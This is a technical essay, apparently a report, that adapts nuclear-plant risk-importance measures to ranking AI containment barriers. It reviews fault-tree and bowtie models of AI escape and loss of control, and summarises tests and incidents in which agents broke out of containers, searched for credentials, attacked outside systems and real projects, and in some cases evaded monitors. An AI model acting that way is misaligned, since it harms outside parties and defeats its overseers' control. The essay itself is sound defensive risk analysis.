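A score can be wrong because the model behind it omits something that the people who run the plant may know about. NEI's panel has at least five members, who together must cover plant operations, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk assessment. They are trained in the limits of their plant's model. They also see whether an item would have crossed a threshold under different assumptions about human error and common-cause failure.

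The panel can move an item from low to high significance, but it cannot downgrade an item rated high by the main risk model or by a separate check on defence in depth. It has more freedom to downgrade when the only evidence for a high rating is a sensitivity study or a model of a hazard such as fire or earthquake. Because of these limits, the panel's mistakes are more likely to waste effort than to remove protection.

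Its members ask whether the item's failure would itself start an accident, whether the emergency procedures rely on it as the only way to do something, and whether the plant depends on operators' actions to make up for a weak design. No importance measure covers these questions. The last one applies equally to monitoring that relies on a person to stop the agent.

After visits to nine pilot sites for the maintenance rule, the NRC judged expert panels an appropriate and practical way to decide which equipment was significant. This is a regulator's opinion of the procedure, which is weaker evidence than a record of which items later caused trouble. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also emphasized the panel's role. It argued that any choice of criteria is somewhat arbitrary, so the panel should see the results of alternative methods and their effect on the overall risk.

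### Limits that practitioners found

Much of the criticism dates from 1998. Cheok and colleagues argued that some common measures do not realistically show how sensitive the risk is, because single scores do not combine simply into group scores. W. E. Vesely, who had helped to define RAW and RRW, published a comment in the same journal. *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) ended the exchange. The advisory committee had Cheok and colleagues' original paper and Vesely's comment when it wrote to the NRC's chairman in 2000.

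Software scores basic events, but an operator maintains valves, pumps and whole systems, so someone has to decide which events belong to which item. The result also depends on how finely the analyst has divided the tree. Suppose the worked tree replaced the failure of monitoring with separate events for a missed detection, an unread alert and a late pause, any of which would make monitoring fail. The three events would split monitoring's FV of 1.00, but each would have monitoring's full RAW of 5.0. This is why NEI adds up the FVs of an item's events but takes the highest RAW.

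RAW also assumes a total loss, which is realistic for a valve closed for maintenance or an agent run without a sandbox, but less so for equipment that merely deteriorates. If the egress filter failed five times as often as in the worked tree, the risk would rise by a factor of 2.3, far below the filter's RAW of 32.8.

NEI deals with deterioration separately. Before a plant relaxes its requirements, analysts multiply the failure probabilities of all the low-significance items at once, for example by 3 to 5, and check that the total risk stays acceptable. If it does not, the plant may have to lower the FV threshold, perhaps to 0.0025, and sort the equipment again. The worked tree has no low-significance group, but tripling the failure probabilities of all five barriers at once multiplies the escape risk by 20, to one escape in about 160 runs. Adding up the effects of tripling each one separately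 would suggest a factor of only about 6.

Truncation, the practice of discarding very improbable cut sets to save computing time, can distort RAW. It hardly changes FV, because the discarded sets contribute almost nothing to the total risk. NEI recommends a cut-off five orders of magnitude below the total risk. Suppose virtual-machine isolation failed only once in two million attempts. Its cut set would have a probability of 0.0000000015, below the cut-off of 0.0000000025, so the software would drop it. No remaining cut set would contain virtual-machine isolation, so assuming its failure would not change the calculated risk, and its RAW would be 1 instead of about 12. NEI therefore warns against relying on a stored list of cut sets and says the best remedy may be to solve the whole model again without the item. A developer who works from the full formula, as in the worked tree, avoids the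 problem.

Because the thresholds are relative, a safer plant can end up with a longer list of significant components. Suppose that losing a certain pump would add three core damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation. At a plant that would otherwise average ten in that time, the pump's RAW is 1.3, which is too low to count as significant. At a plant that would otherwise average only one, its RAW is 4, and it counts as significant.

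The advisory committee found that plants also combined the thresholds differently. In one scheme, an item ranked high if its FV exceeded 0.1, if its RAW exceeded 100, or if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2. The committee said nobody knew how such choices related to the actual frequency of accidents.

An absolute threshold would avoid this. EPRI's *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288*, part of the NRC's review of an Electric Power Research Institute method, discusses a proposal to treat pipes and similar components as low-significance if each contributes less than one core damage accident per million years. AI developers would find such a rule harder to apply because an absolute contribution depends on the probability of an attempt, which is poorly known. That probability cancels out of FV and RAW.

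Some plants chose a method that does not use importance scores. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, compared the scores with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which starts from the combinations of working equipment that prevent the accident. The advisory committee thought this approach might be good for defence in depth.

On the worked tree, a developer could require two separate ways of preventing an escape, neither of which relies on the agent's good behaviour. Monitoring provides one. The egress filter and credential isolation together provide another, but with the illustrative inputs both hold in only 69% of attempts. Combining the filter with the shared service and virtual-machine isolation requires one more barrier, but all three hold in 92% of attempts. Unlike the thresholds, this approach divides the barriers into two groups. The developer would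 guard the filter, the shared service, virtual-machine isolation and monitoring most strictly, and could be less strict about credential isolation, which has the lowest RAW.

The NRC remains open to numerical risk results despite these objections. Its broad July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use such results to show that a change to a plant adds no more than minimal risk. It would also offer quality assurance rules that vary with each item's contribution to risk.

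### What carries over to AI containment

The plants' thresholds are based on far more data than AI developers have. According to NEI, American reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years by 2005, with records of how their equipment performed. The industry pools its experience, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* describes how analysts collect and classify the rare events in which several components fail together. A plant that uses 50.69 must also submit its risk model to peer review against criteria that the NRC has endorsed, and there is no comparable standard for containment trees.

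Plants can also notice when they have made a mistake. NEI wants the deterioration study to use a multiplier that routine monitoring could detect. For the worked tree, 10,000 runs a year would include 500 attempts, and the egress filter would fail in about five of them. If the filter failed three times as often, the developer would see about 15 failures, enough to notice the change. But if agents made an attempt in only one run in 20,000, the developer would see one attempt every two years and could not tell a good filter from a poor one. To learn anything sooner, the developer would have to provoke attempts.

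A valve in a nuclear plant may stick because of wear or poor maintenance, but the failure is not planned or timed to do the most harm. An AI agent can probe several barriers and concentrate on the weakest, so a barrier's failure probability in ordinary use may be a poor guide to how likely it is to fail against a determined attempt.

The plants' treatment of poorly known hazards is more useful to an AI developer than their thresholds. For fires and earthquakes, some plants have only rough screening studies, and NEI considers importance measures unsuitable there because some scenarios in a screening study are much more realistic than others. Instead, everything the study relies on to keep the risk low counts as significant unless a full risk model justifies treating it as less important. A developer who followed this precedent could use rough importance scores to decide which barrier to strengthen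 first, but not to justify neglecting one.

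## AI risk models built on expert judgement

Most people who have built quantitative models of AI risk have relied on their own or other experts' judgement, because they lack the failure records that nuclear operators have. They have used judgement to decide both the structure of a model (which events must occur together to cause the top event) and the probability of each event. In the models that include containment, its rank depends more on the structure than on the probabilities.

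### Containment as one of six conditions

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) presented an early model called ASI-PATH, a fault tree without probabilities that shows how an AI could seize control from humanity and cause a global catastrophe. It starts from a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people. For the catastrophe to occur, six conditions must all hold. Superintelligence must be attainable in this way, somebody must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

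Barrett and Baum left out numbers because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. Even without numbers, the tree's structure determines some importance measures. A catastrophe requires all six conditions, including containment failure, so each has an FV of 1, like monitoring in the worked tree. Each is also critical in exactly one of the 32 combinations of the other five. Perfect containment would therefore prevent the catastrophe in this tree, but the structure gives no reason to work on containment before working on safe goals.

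The choice of gate one level further down greatly affects the importance values. Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, to cover both limiting an AI's self-improvement and confining the superintelligence that results. They write that containment fails if either measure fails, which is an OR gate, but then restate this with an "and", which implies an AND gate. Suppose each measure independently fails half the time. Under an OR gate, containment fails 75% of the time, and perfecting one measure lowers that to 50%, so each has an FV of 0.33. Under an AND gate, containment fails 25% of the time, and perfecting either measure removes the risk entirely, so each has an FV of 1. The AND gate seems to fit the idea better, since an AI that never improves itself leaves no superintelligence to confine.

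Elsewhere in the model, Barrett and Baum labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because they were unsure how measures for safe goals combine. They suggest calculating the tree with each version of the gate, perhaps assigning a probability to each. An analyst of containment barriers could do the same when two engineers disagree about whether one barrier backs up another.

### A bowtie study of losing control

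A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree, which leads from threats to a top event, to an event tree, which leads from that event to its consequences. A preprint from June 2026 used one to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. This top event is much larger than the one in the worked tree, an escape during a single run, but the arithmetic is similar. The model multiplies the base probability of each of six threats arising by the failure probabilities of the barriers against that threat, then adds the six results to get the total probability.

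| Threat | Base probability | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.6, compute controls 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0162 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Red-team testing 0.5, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.4 | 0.0198 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.6, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0270 |
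| Lock-in of bad values | 0.12 | Value-update protocols 0.55, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.0149 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.6, compute controls 0.4 | 0.0218 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.0248 |

Compute controls limit the computing power available for training AI. Alignment techniques are training methods that keep an AI to its intended goals. Deceptive alignment means that an AI only pretends to share those goals. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction.

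The paths' probabilities add up to 0.1244, or 12.4%. To represent uncertainty, the study gave each input a triangular distribution, defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Sandboxing's failure probability, for example, ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, with 0.6 the most likely value. The study ran 1,000 Monte Carlo iterations, each with a random value for every input. The median probability of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above 12.4% because the ranges for some threats extend further above the most likely value than below it.

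The study does not report importance measures, but its inputs are enough to calculate them. The next table gives scores calculated from those inputs for six of the study's eleven barriers. The last column shows how far the total rises or falls when a barrier's failure probability is set to either end of its range.

| Barrier | Paths | FV | RAW | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 10.4% |
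| Compute controls | 3 | 0.46 | 1.70 | 11.6% |
| International governance | 2 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 6.5% |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 6.7% |
| Access control | 1 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 4.4% |
| Sandboxing | 1 | 0.13 | 1.09 | 2.2% |

The order by FV follows the number of paths in which each barrier appears, because the paths are of similar size and the failure probabilities all lie between 0.4 and 0.65. All the RAWs are low because every barrier fails about half the time. Under the thresholds that nuclear plants use, every barrier would count as significant by FV and none by RAW.

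The study's own sensitivity analysis moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges. Apart from the base probabilities of the threats, alignment techniques had the largest effect, about 10.5% in each direction. This is almost exactly their FV (0.47) multiplied by the largest relative change in their failure probability (0.1 from 0.45, or 22%), which gives 10.4%. The small difference comes from the lopsided threat ranges.

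But the study did not vary the failure probability of compute controls. That probability can move by 25%, which gives a swing of 11.6% by the same calculation and would have ranked compute controls first among the barriers. Interpretability and monitoring, also left out, would have ranked third. A sensitivity chart includes only the inputs that the analyst chose to vary, and it tends to rank those with wide ranges higher.

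### Why sandboxing scores so low

Sandboxing has the lowest RAW of the eleven barriers and the second-lowest FV. Removing every sandbox would raise the probability of losing control only from 12.4% to 13.5%. Taken at face value, this result implies that sandboxes are hardly worth having.

The failure probability of 0.6 has a weak basis, mainly informal role-play experiments in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, who plays the guard, to let it out. The guard gave in in many of the games but not all. According to the study's notes, the range of 0.5 to 0.7 is an inference and does not appear in any source. The games test how well a person resists persuasion, so they provide no evidence about whether a virtual machine or an egress filter holds.

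A better estimate would not change the result much, however. If a sandbox failed in only 2% of cases, the illustrative value for virtual-machine isolation in the worked tree, its RAW would rise from 1.09 to 1.24 and it would rank sixth of eleven. Even if it almost never failed, its RAW would be at most 1.25, because it guards only one of six paths.

The study does not explain why a sandbox would hinder an AI that is improving itself but do nothing against one that seeks power, deceives its developers or resists being shut down. Adding sandboxing to the four other threats that originate in the AI, with the same failure probability of 0.6, lowers the total to 9.1%. Sandboxing's FV rises from 0.13 to 0.73, the highest, and its RAW rises to 1.49, the third highest. In ASI-PATH, where containment is a barrier on every route to catastrophe, its FV is 1. The importance of containment therefore differs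 between these models mainly because it is placed differently in each.

The study set the failure probability of alignment techniques using the philosopher Toby Ord's 1-in-10 estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI and a survey in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. These inputs are weak because they are estimates of the final outcome, and alignment failure is only one step towards it. The study also reports that its 12.8% result agrees with expert estimates, but this agreement is not independent support because some of the same estimates went into the model.

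### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of 11.3% to 14.4% looks very narrow for an event that may happen decades from now. One survey the study cites gave a range of 10% to 80% for losing control of a superintelligent system. The study suggests that its barriers and distributions constrain the outcome more than some subjective expert views do. A simpler explanation for the narrow interval is that the study drew each input independently, so errors tended to cancel out.

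The random draws give a typical path a standard deviation of about 20% of its average. In a given iteration, some paths come out high and others low, so the standard deviation of the sum of all six is only about 9%. If the six paths rose and fell together, it would be about 21%, and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

The estimates might move together because someone who underestimates how capable AI will be by 2070 is likely to underestimate several of the threats at once. When the study's sensitivity analysis moved all six base probabilities together, the low ends of their ranges gave 8.2% and the high ends gave 17.9%. This range is three times as wide as the interval that is supposed to reflect all the inputs, even though it comes from only one group of them. With every threat and every barrier at its low end, the published inputs give 4.3%, and with all of them at the high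 end they give 30.1%. These extremes are unlikely, but a shared mistake in the experts' outlook would push the result towards one of them.

Drawing values independently also models one barrier as several. Alignment techniques appear under three threats, apparently with a separate draw for each, so they can be strong against deception and weak against value lock-in in the same iteration.

The ranking of barriers is more stable than the total probability of losing control. Moving the threats' base probabilities from the low to the high ends of their ranges more than doubles the total, but sandboxing's FV stays between 0.12 and 0.13, and alignment techniques and compute controls remain first and second. Changing the probability of an attempt has much the same effect in the worked tree.

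### A model of escape from a test environment

A more recent model has a top event much closer to the worked tree's. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, modelled an incident like the one in July 2026 as a chain of five stages, all of which must happen. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to improve its score, escapes its environment, obtains usable access to another system, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection.

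Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and simulated 100,000 runs for each of four configurations. Four controls (isolation, credential control, monitoring and authorisation) each have a strength between 0 and 1, which averages 0.29 for a weak control and 0.78 for a strong one. Each stage has an equation that calculates a probability from the agent's capability and the strength of the relevant controls.

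| Configuration | Simulated incidents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All controls weak | 2.50% | – |
| Strong isolation only | 1.87% | 25% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% | 56% |
| All controls strong | 0.30% | 88% |

Monitoring ranks well above isolation, partly because it has two effects in the equations. It shortens the time an agent keeps its access and makes detection more likely, while isolation affects only the escape stage. Isolation here includes egress enforcement, so it covers more than one barrier of the worked tree, and the result does not rank the egress filter against the virtual machine.

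The authors did not simulate strong credential control or strong authorisation on its own, but putting the average value of each input into their equations gives a rough estimate of each barrier's effect. Strong monitoring cuts the risk by 56%, credential control by 43%, isolation by 32% and authorisation by 17%. These reductions are approximate (the simulation gave 25% for isolation), but their order matches the authors' sensitivity analysis. If monitoring affected detection alone, it would cut the risk by only 34%, and credential control would rank first. The top rank therefore depends on where the authors placed the barrier, as it did with sandboxing in the bowtie study.

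Ozer and colleagues tested their results by multiplying every coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25 and repeating this 300 times. The configuration with all controls strong had the lowest risk every time, and the one with all controls weak had the highest. This provides limited reassurance because a factor in that range cannot make a helpful control harmful, so strengthening all four controls was bound to give the lowest risk, apart from simulation noise.

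The paper does not report how often monitoring stayed ahead of isolation across the 300 repetitions, which a developer would want to know. If every coefficient shifts by a quarter in isolation's favour, the rough calculation puts isolation ahead, with a reduction of 46% compared with 39% for monitoring. That combination is extreme, so monitoring probably led in most repetitions.

Monitoring and credential control are also the top two barriers by FV in the worked tree. But both sets of inputs are invented, so the agreement is little evidence about real barriers. It mostly reflects the choice, in both cases, to give monitoring a broad role and make credentials a necessary step on at least one route.

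### Asking experts for failure probabilities

Better expert estimates would remove one source of error. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review of methods, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call expert judgement essential for new risks but warn that it is prone to bias and hard to check against reality. People tend to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. After a well-publicised escape, experts may therefore overestimate the weakness of the barrier that failed and neglect the others.

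The review recommends formal procedures, diverse panels and training in estimating probabilities. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, a facilitator summarises their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a dominant personality to sway the group.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi. For each step in a scenario, an expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval. The analysts fit a distribution to each answer and sample from all the experts' distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation, so disagreement between experts widens the range of the final result. The bowtie study reduced its literature to one range per input, which hides such disagreement. Murray and colleagues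 have tested their method mostly on AI-assisted cyberattacks but also intend it for loss of control. Nobody appears to have used it yet to estimate failure probabilities for containment barriers.

The question would need careful wording, because an expert who is asked "How likely is the egress filter to fail?" may think of ordinary faults rather than of an agent that is trying to get out. Touzet and colleagues describe an earlier study by Murray that handled a similar problem well. Cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. A developer could ask experts about an agent and a barrier in the same way, to get an estimate for each level of capability.

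Few people know both AI agents and containment engineering, so there may not be enough experts to ask. Murray and colleagues therefore explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with human experts'. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies language models as simulated expert panels, cites earlier work in which models' scenario ratings correlated only moderately with people's and leaned positive. A simulated panel could help identify which inputs need a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for judging a barrier strong.

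In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors choose from nine bands of likelihood, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion, instead of estimating exact probabilities. They argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

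Bands this wide would work for ranking barriers if the barriers differed by orders of magnitude, as aerospace components often do. They would be little use for the bowtie study, where every failure probability would fall in the top band and the highest FV is only four times the lowest. In the worked tree, they would put credential isolation and monitoring in the same band and the egress filter in a different one.

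When assessors disagree even after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-supported estimate. This is sensible for estimating total risk, where underestimation is the greater danger, but it can distort a ranking. Suppose one engineer puts the egress filter's failure probability at 0.01, as in the worked tree, and another puts it at 0.05. Using the higher value raises the filter's FV from 0.32 to 0.70, which moves it from fourth place to second, and lowers its RAW from 32.8 to 14.4. The cautious estimate therefore makes improving the filter seem more important and losing it seem less harmful. A developer who wants a ranking should calculate it with both values to see whether the order changes.

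Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, doubt that such numbers are worth having. They argue that quantifying loss of control fails at every stage because nobody has an established way to divide it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply inputs. They also object that fault trees and bowties trace accidents to failed parts, and so miss hazards that arise from interactions when no single part has failed.

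The first three objections are strong against the bowtie study, whose top event covers everything from runaway self-improvement to misuse. They are weaker against a tree for a single run, because its steps are concrete, agents have actually escaped, and a model's inclination to attempt an escape cancels out of the ranking if it is independent of the barriers. The objection about interactions applies to both, since even careful estimates for separate barriers cannot show how those barriers affect one another.

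## Tests of single barriers

Controlled tests can replace some of this guesswork with counts. Testers build an environment, run an agent in it many times, and record how often it attempts something forbidden or gets past a barrier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models, distinguishes what a model can do from what it will do when it has the opportunity, and considers what it will do much harder to test. In the worked tree, what an agent will do determines the probability of an attempt (A), and what it can do determines how often the barriers fail.

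### How often agents attempt to get out

One way to estimate A is to place an agent in a deliberately weakened sandbox and count the runs in which it uses credentials or files from outside. Because the sandbox is weak, the count mostly reflects how often the agent tries to exceed its limits, so it helps estimate A rather than V, the failure of virtual-machine isolation. The count may slightly understate the attempt rate because it omits attempts that fail even against a weak barrier. Small differences between models mean little, since if two models both had rates of about 3%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points even with 1,000 runs each.

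Instructions can greatly change how often a model takes malicious action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so the model could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious action against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Two cases are too few for a precise rate, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.4%, is far below 12%.

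OpenAI found a similar effect after its July 2026 incident, when it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could cut this rate to less than 1% of what it was with the lighter prompts used for research models. This ratio does not give a value for A, but a hundredfold cut from the illustrative 0.05 would lower the escape probability to one in about 330,000 runs. To get the same reduction by improving monitoring instead, a developer would have to cut monitoring's failure rate from one attempt in five to one in 500.

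Replays are another way to measure attempts. Testers restart a model from a saved point in an earlier run and repeat what follows many times. AISI and Anthropic both did this after Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during an AISI test. The original test could not provide a rate for each model. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but one agent took most of the 19, and the two models may not have faced the same conditions.

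Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs in Anthropic's replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These percentages are the probability of an attack once a run has reached a particular point. If only one run in ten got that far, A would be about 8% for Mythos 5.

AISI's replays tested whether better information would stop the model. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often agreed that an attack would do harm.

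This result seems to conflict with the thirtyfold drop in Astra's rate, but the models and the information they received both differed. Astra's instructions set a limit before work began, whereas Mythos 5 learned a fact about its target after an attack had begun. Developers should probably state limits at the start rather than rely on an agent to infer them from the harm it might cause.

Models attempt to escape far less often in ordinary work than in these tests. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra regenerate it with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover acts such as deleting data as well as bypassing security controls, so the rate of escape attempts should be lower. But the monitor may have missed some attempts, and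 a full run has many turns, so the rate per run could be higher.

### The attempt rates in the worked tree

The next table uses these rates as A in the worked tree, along with two assumed rates, 3.1% for a cautious model and 39% for a reckless one. The barriers keep their illustrative failure probabilities.

| Source of the rate | A | Escape probability | One escape in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless model (assumed) | 0.39 | 0.0024 | 420 runs |
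| Astra, internet access not mentioned | 0.12 | 0.00073 | 1,400 runs |
| Worked tree (illustrative) | 0.05 | 0.000305 | 3,300 runs |
| Cautious model (assumed) | 0.031 | 0.00019 | 5,300 runs |
| Astra, internet access ruled out | 0.004 | 0.000024 | 41,000 runs |
| Astra, simulated coding tasks | 0.00063 | 0.0000038 | 260,000 runs |

Replacing the cautious model with the reckless one makes an escape about 13 times as likely, and the highest figure in the table is more than 600 times the lowest. But the barriers rank in the same order in every row, because A cancels out of their FV and RAW.

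The value of an improvement depends on the model. Halving the failure probability of credential isolation prevents about a third of escapes with either model, but over 10,000 runs that would be 0.6 escapes with the cautious model and 8 with the reckless one. A developer needs tests of the barriers themselves to choose which one to improve.

### Isolation

There is still little research on this question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts six papers that test whether agents can break out of their environment or otherwise misuse it. The most useful for V is *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks. In each task, the model had to escape from a container with a known weakness and read a file on the host. The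 host was itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

Each model had five runs per task, or about 90 in all, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. On the seven tasks of medium difficulty, each escaped in 40% of runs. No model escaped in any of its 25 runs on the five hardest tasks.

Some of the lower scores may reflect reluctance rather than inability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. A developer who took 27% as the limit of the model's ability could underestimate the risk of escape.

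AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported in March 2026 that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five runs. It had up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the earlier models. Success in the original tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so part of the gain may come from the larger budget. A failure rate for isolation is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the model and token budget tested.

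These rates cannot go directly into the worked tree. The tasks test containers, and breaking out of a virtual machine was outside their scope. Each container also had a weakness that the researchers had put there. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended site. For a real system, the failure probability has two parts:

V = probability that a usable weakness exists × probability that the agent finds and uses it

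Suppose a developer used containers and one in 20 had a weakness that was moderately hard to exploit. If the agent exploited that weakness 40% of the time, V would be 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, the illustrative value. If a new model always succeeded, V would rise to 0.05 with no change to the containers, and the escape probability would rise by 28%. Isolation's FV would rise from 0.19 to 0.36, level with the shared service and above the egress filter, which would fall to 0.25. Unlike a change in A, a change in the agent's skill at getting past one barrier can reorder the list.

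The benchmark helps estimate only the agent's part of this product. Some evidence suggests that even carefully built environments have weaknesses. While developing the tasks, the researchers found four unintended ways out. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Neither observation shows how common such weaknesses are, but a developer could estimate this by inspecting a sample of its own containers.

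Failed attempts to break isolation may also help monitoring. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it. A crash in a real deployment would end the attempt and probably attract attention.

### The egress filter, credentials and shared services

There is evidence that egress filters can have flaws, but little evidence of how often those flaws matter. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product. The flaw appeared to be long-standing, and AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The finding does not show how many filters have such flaws or how often an agent would discover one unaided.

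An egress filter is unlikely to fail at random, once in every hundred attempts. A flaw remains until somebody fixes it, and an agent that knows about it can get through every time. The illustrative failure probability of 0.01 is better understood as an average over many possible filters, most of which almost always hold and a few of which almost never do. For a developer with one of the bad filters, the escape risk could approach the usual figure multiplied by the filter's RAW of 32.8.

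*SandboxBench*, an older benchmark in Inspect Evals, scores three types of barrier separately. With hints in its instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro escaped from five of eight containers, got past all three network restrictions, and found planted credentials in three of four challenges. It did not escape from the only container without a deliberate weakness, and in the credential challenge it failed, the service it was supposed to search did not exist.

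Using these scores as failure probabilities would give a misleading ranking. With E at 1, the direct route would always be open, so credential isolation, the shared service and virtual-machine isolation would all have an FV of zero. These zeros would result entirely from how the testers built the challenges.

Finding credentials that testers planted also differs from finding ones that a developer forgot. An audit would estimate C better by searching a random sample of the agents' environments for working keys and recording the share that contain one. The estimate might need adjusting for each new model, because OpenAI found that its monitor flagged searches for credentials more often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

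None of these tests measures how often an agent takes over a shared service. OpenAI plans regular automated testing that covers supporting services, and other developers could test copies of their own package mirrors and caches. With the illustrative inputs, credential isolation and the shared service rank second and third by FV, so better estimates for these two would improve the ranking more than measuring attempts again.

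### Monitoring

After the July incident, OpenAI checked how its newer monitoring would have performed on the same activity. It concluded that its reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into the other company's systems. That would have been ample warning if staff had followed the company's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

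OpenAI also ran its action reviewer, a second model that checks commands needing special permission, on a set of runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. If an escape needed three such actions and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, all three would get past it 12.5% of the time. With an 80% chance per action, this falls to 0.8%. The real rate is probably higher than this calculation gives, because a reviewer that misses one step of a plan is more likely to miss the next.

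Neither replay provides a value for M, the failure of monitoring. Both replays cover the same incident, which OpenAI had already studied when it expanded its monitoring, so an escape that looked different might go unnoticed. The agents also had no chance to react. An agent whose commands were blocked might give up or look for something the reviewer would allow.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When told to evade the company's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. The results are more encouraging for highly destructive actions, which a monitor can often detect from the actions alone. Still, OpenAI warns that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring if later models continue the trend. A value of M from last year's model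 may therefore be too low for this year's.

### When a barrier never fails in testing

A good barrier may survive every attempt in a test, but its failure probability is still not zero. If that probability is p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small p, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

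The bound is useful only when n is large. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra 20,000 times on a simulated research task with a prompt explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do. OpenAI reports that the model never falsified data in these runs, so the rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015%. By contrast, the 25 failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench's hardest tasks could rule out only success rates above about 12%. That bound applied only to the models tested, as Mythos Preview soon showed.

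To confirm that the egress filter fails in no more than 1% of attempts, a developer would need about 300 attempts without a failure. If A were 0.05, ordinary operation would take 6,000 runs to produce that many attempts, so instructing an agent to break out is much faster.

Confirming a barrier's position in the ranking takes a similar effort. With the other inputs at their illustrative values, the filter ranks below the shared service by FV only if its failure probability is under 0.0148. About 200 attempts without a failure would establish that. One failure among them would raise the upper bound on that probability to 0.024, high enough for the filter to rank above both the shared service and credential isolation. After 30 attempts without a failure, the probability could still be as high as 0.1, which would give the filter an FV of 0.83, second only to monitoring.

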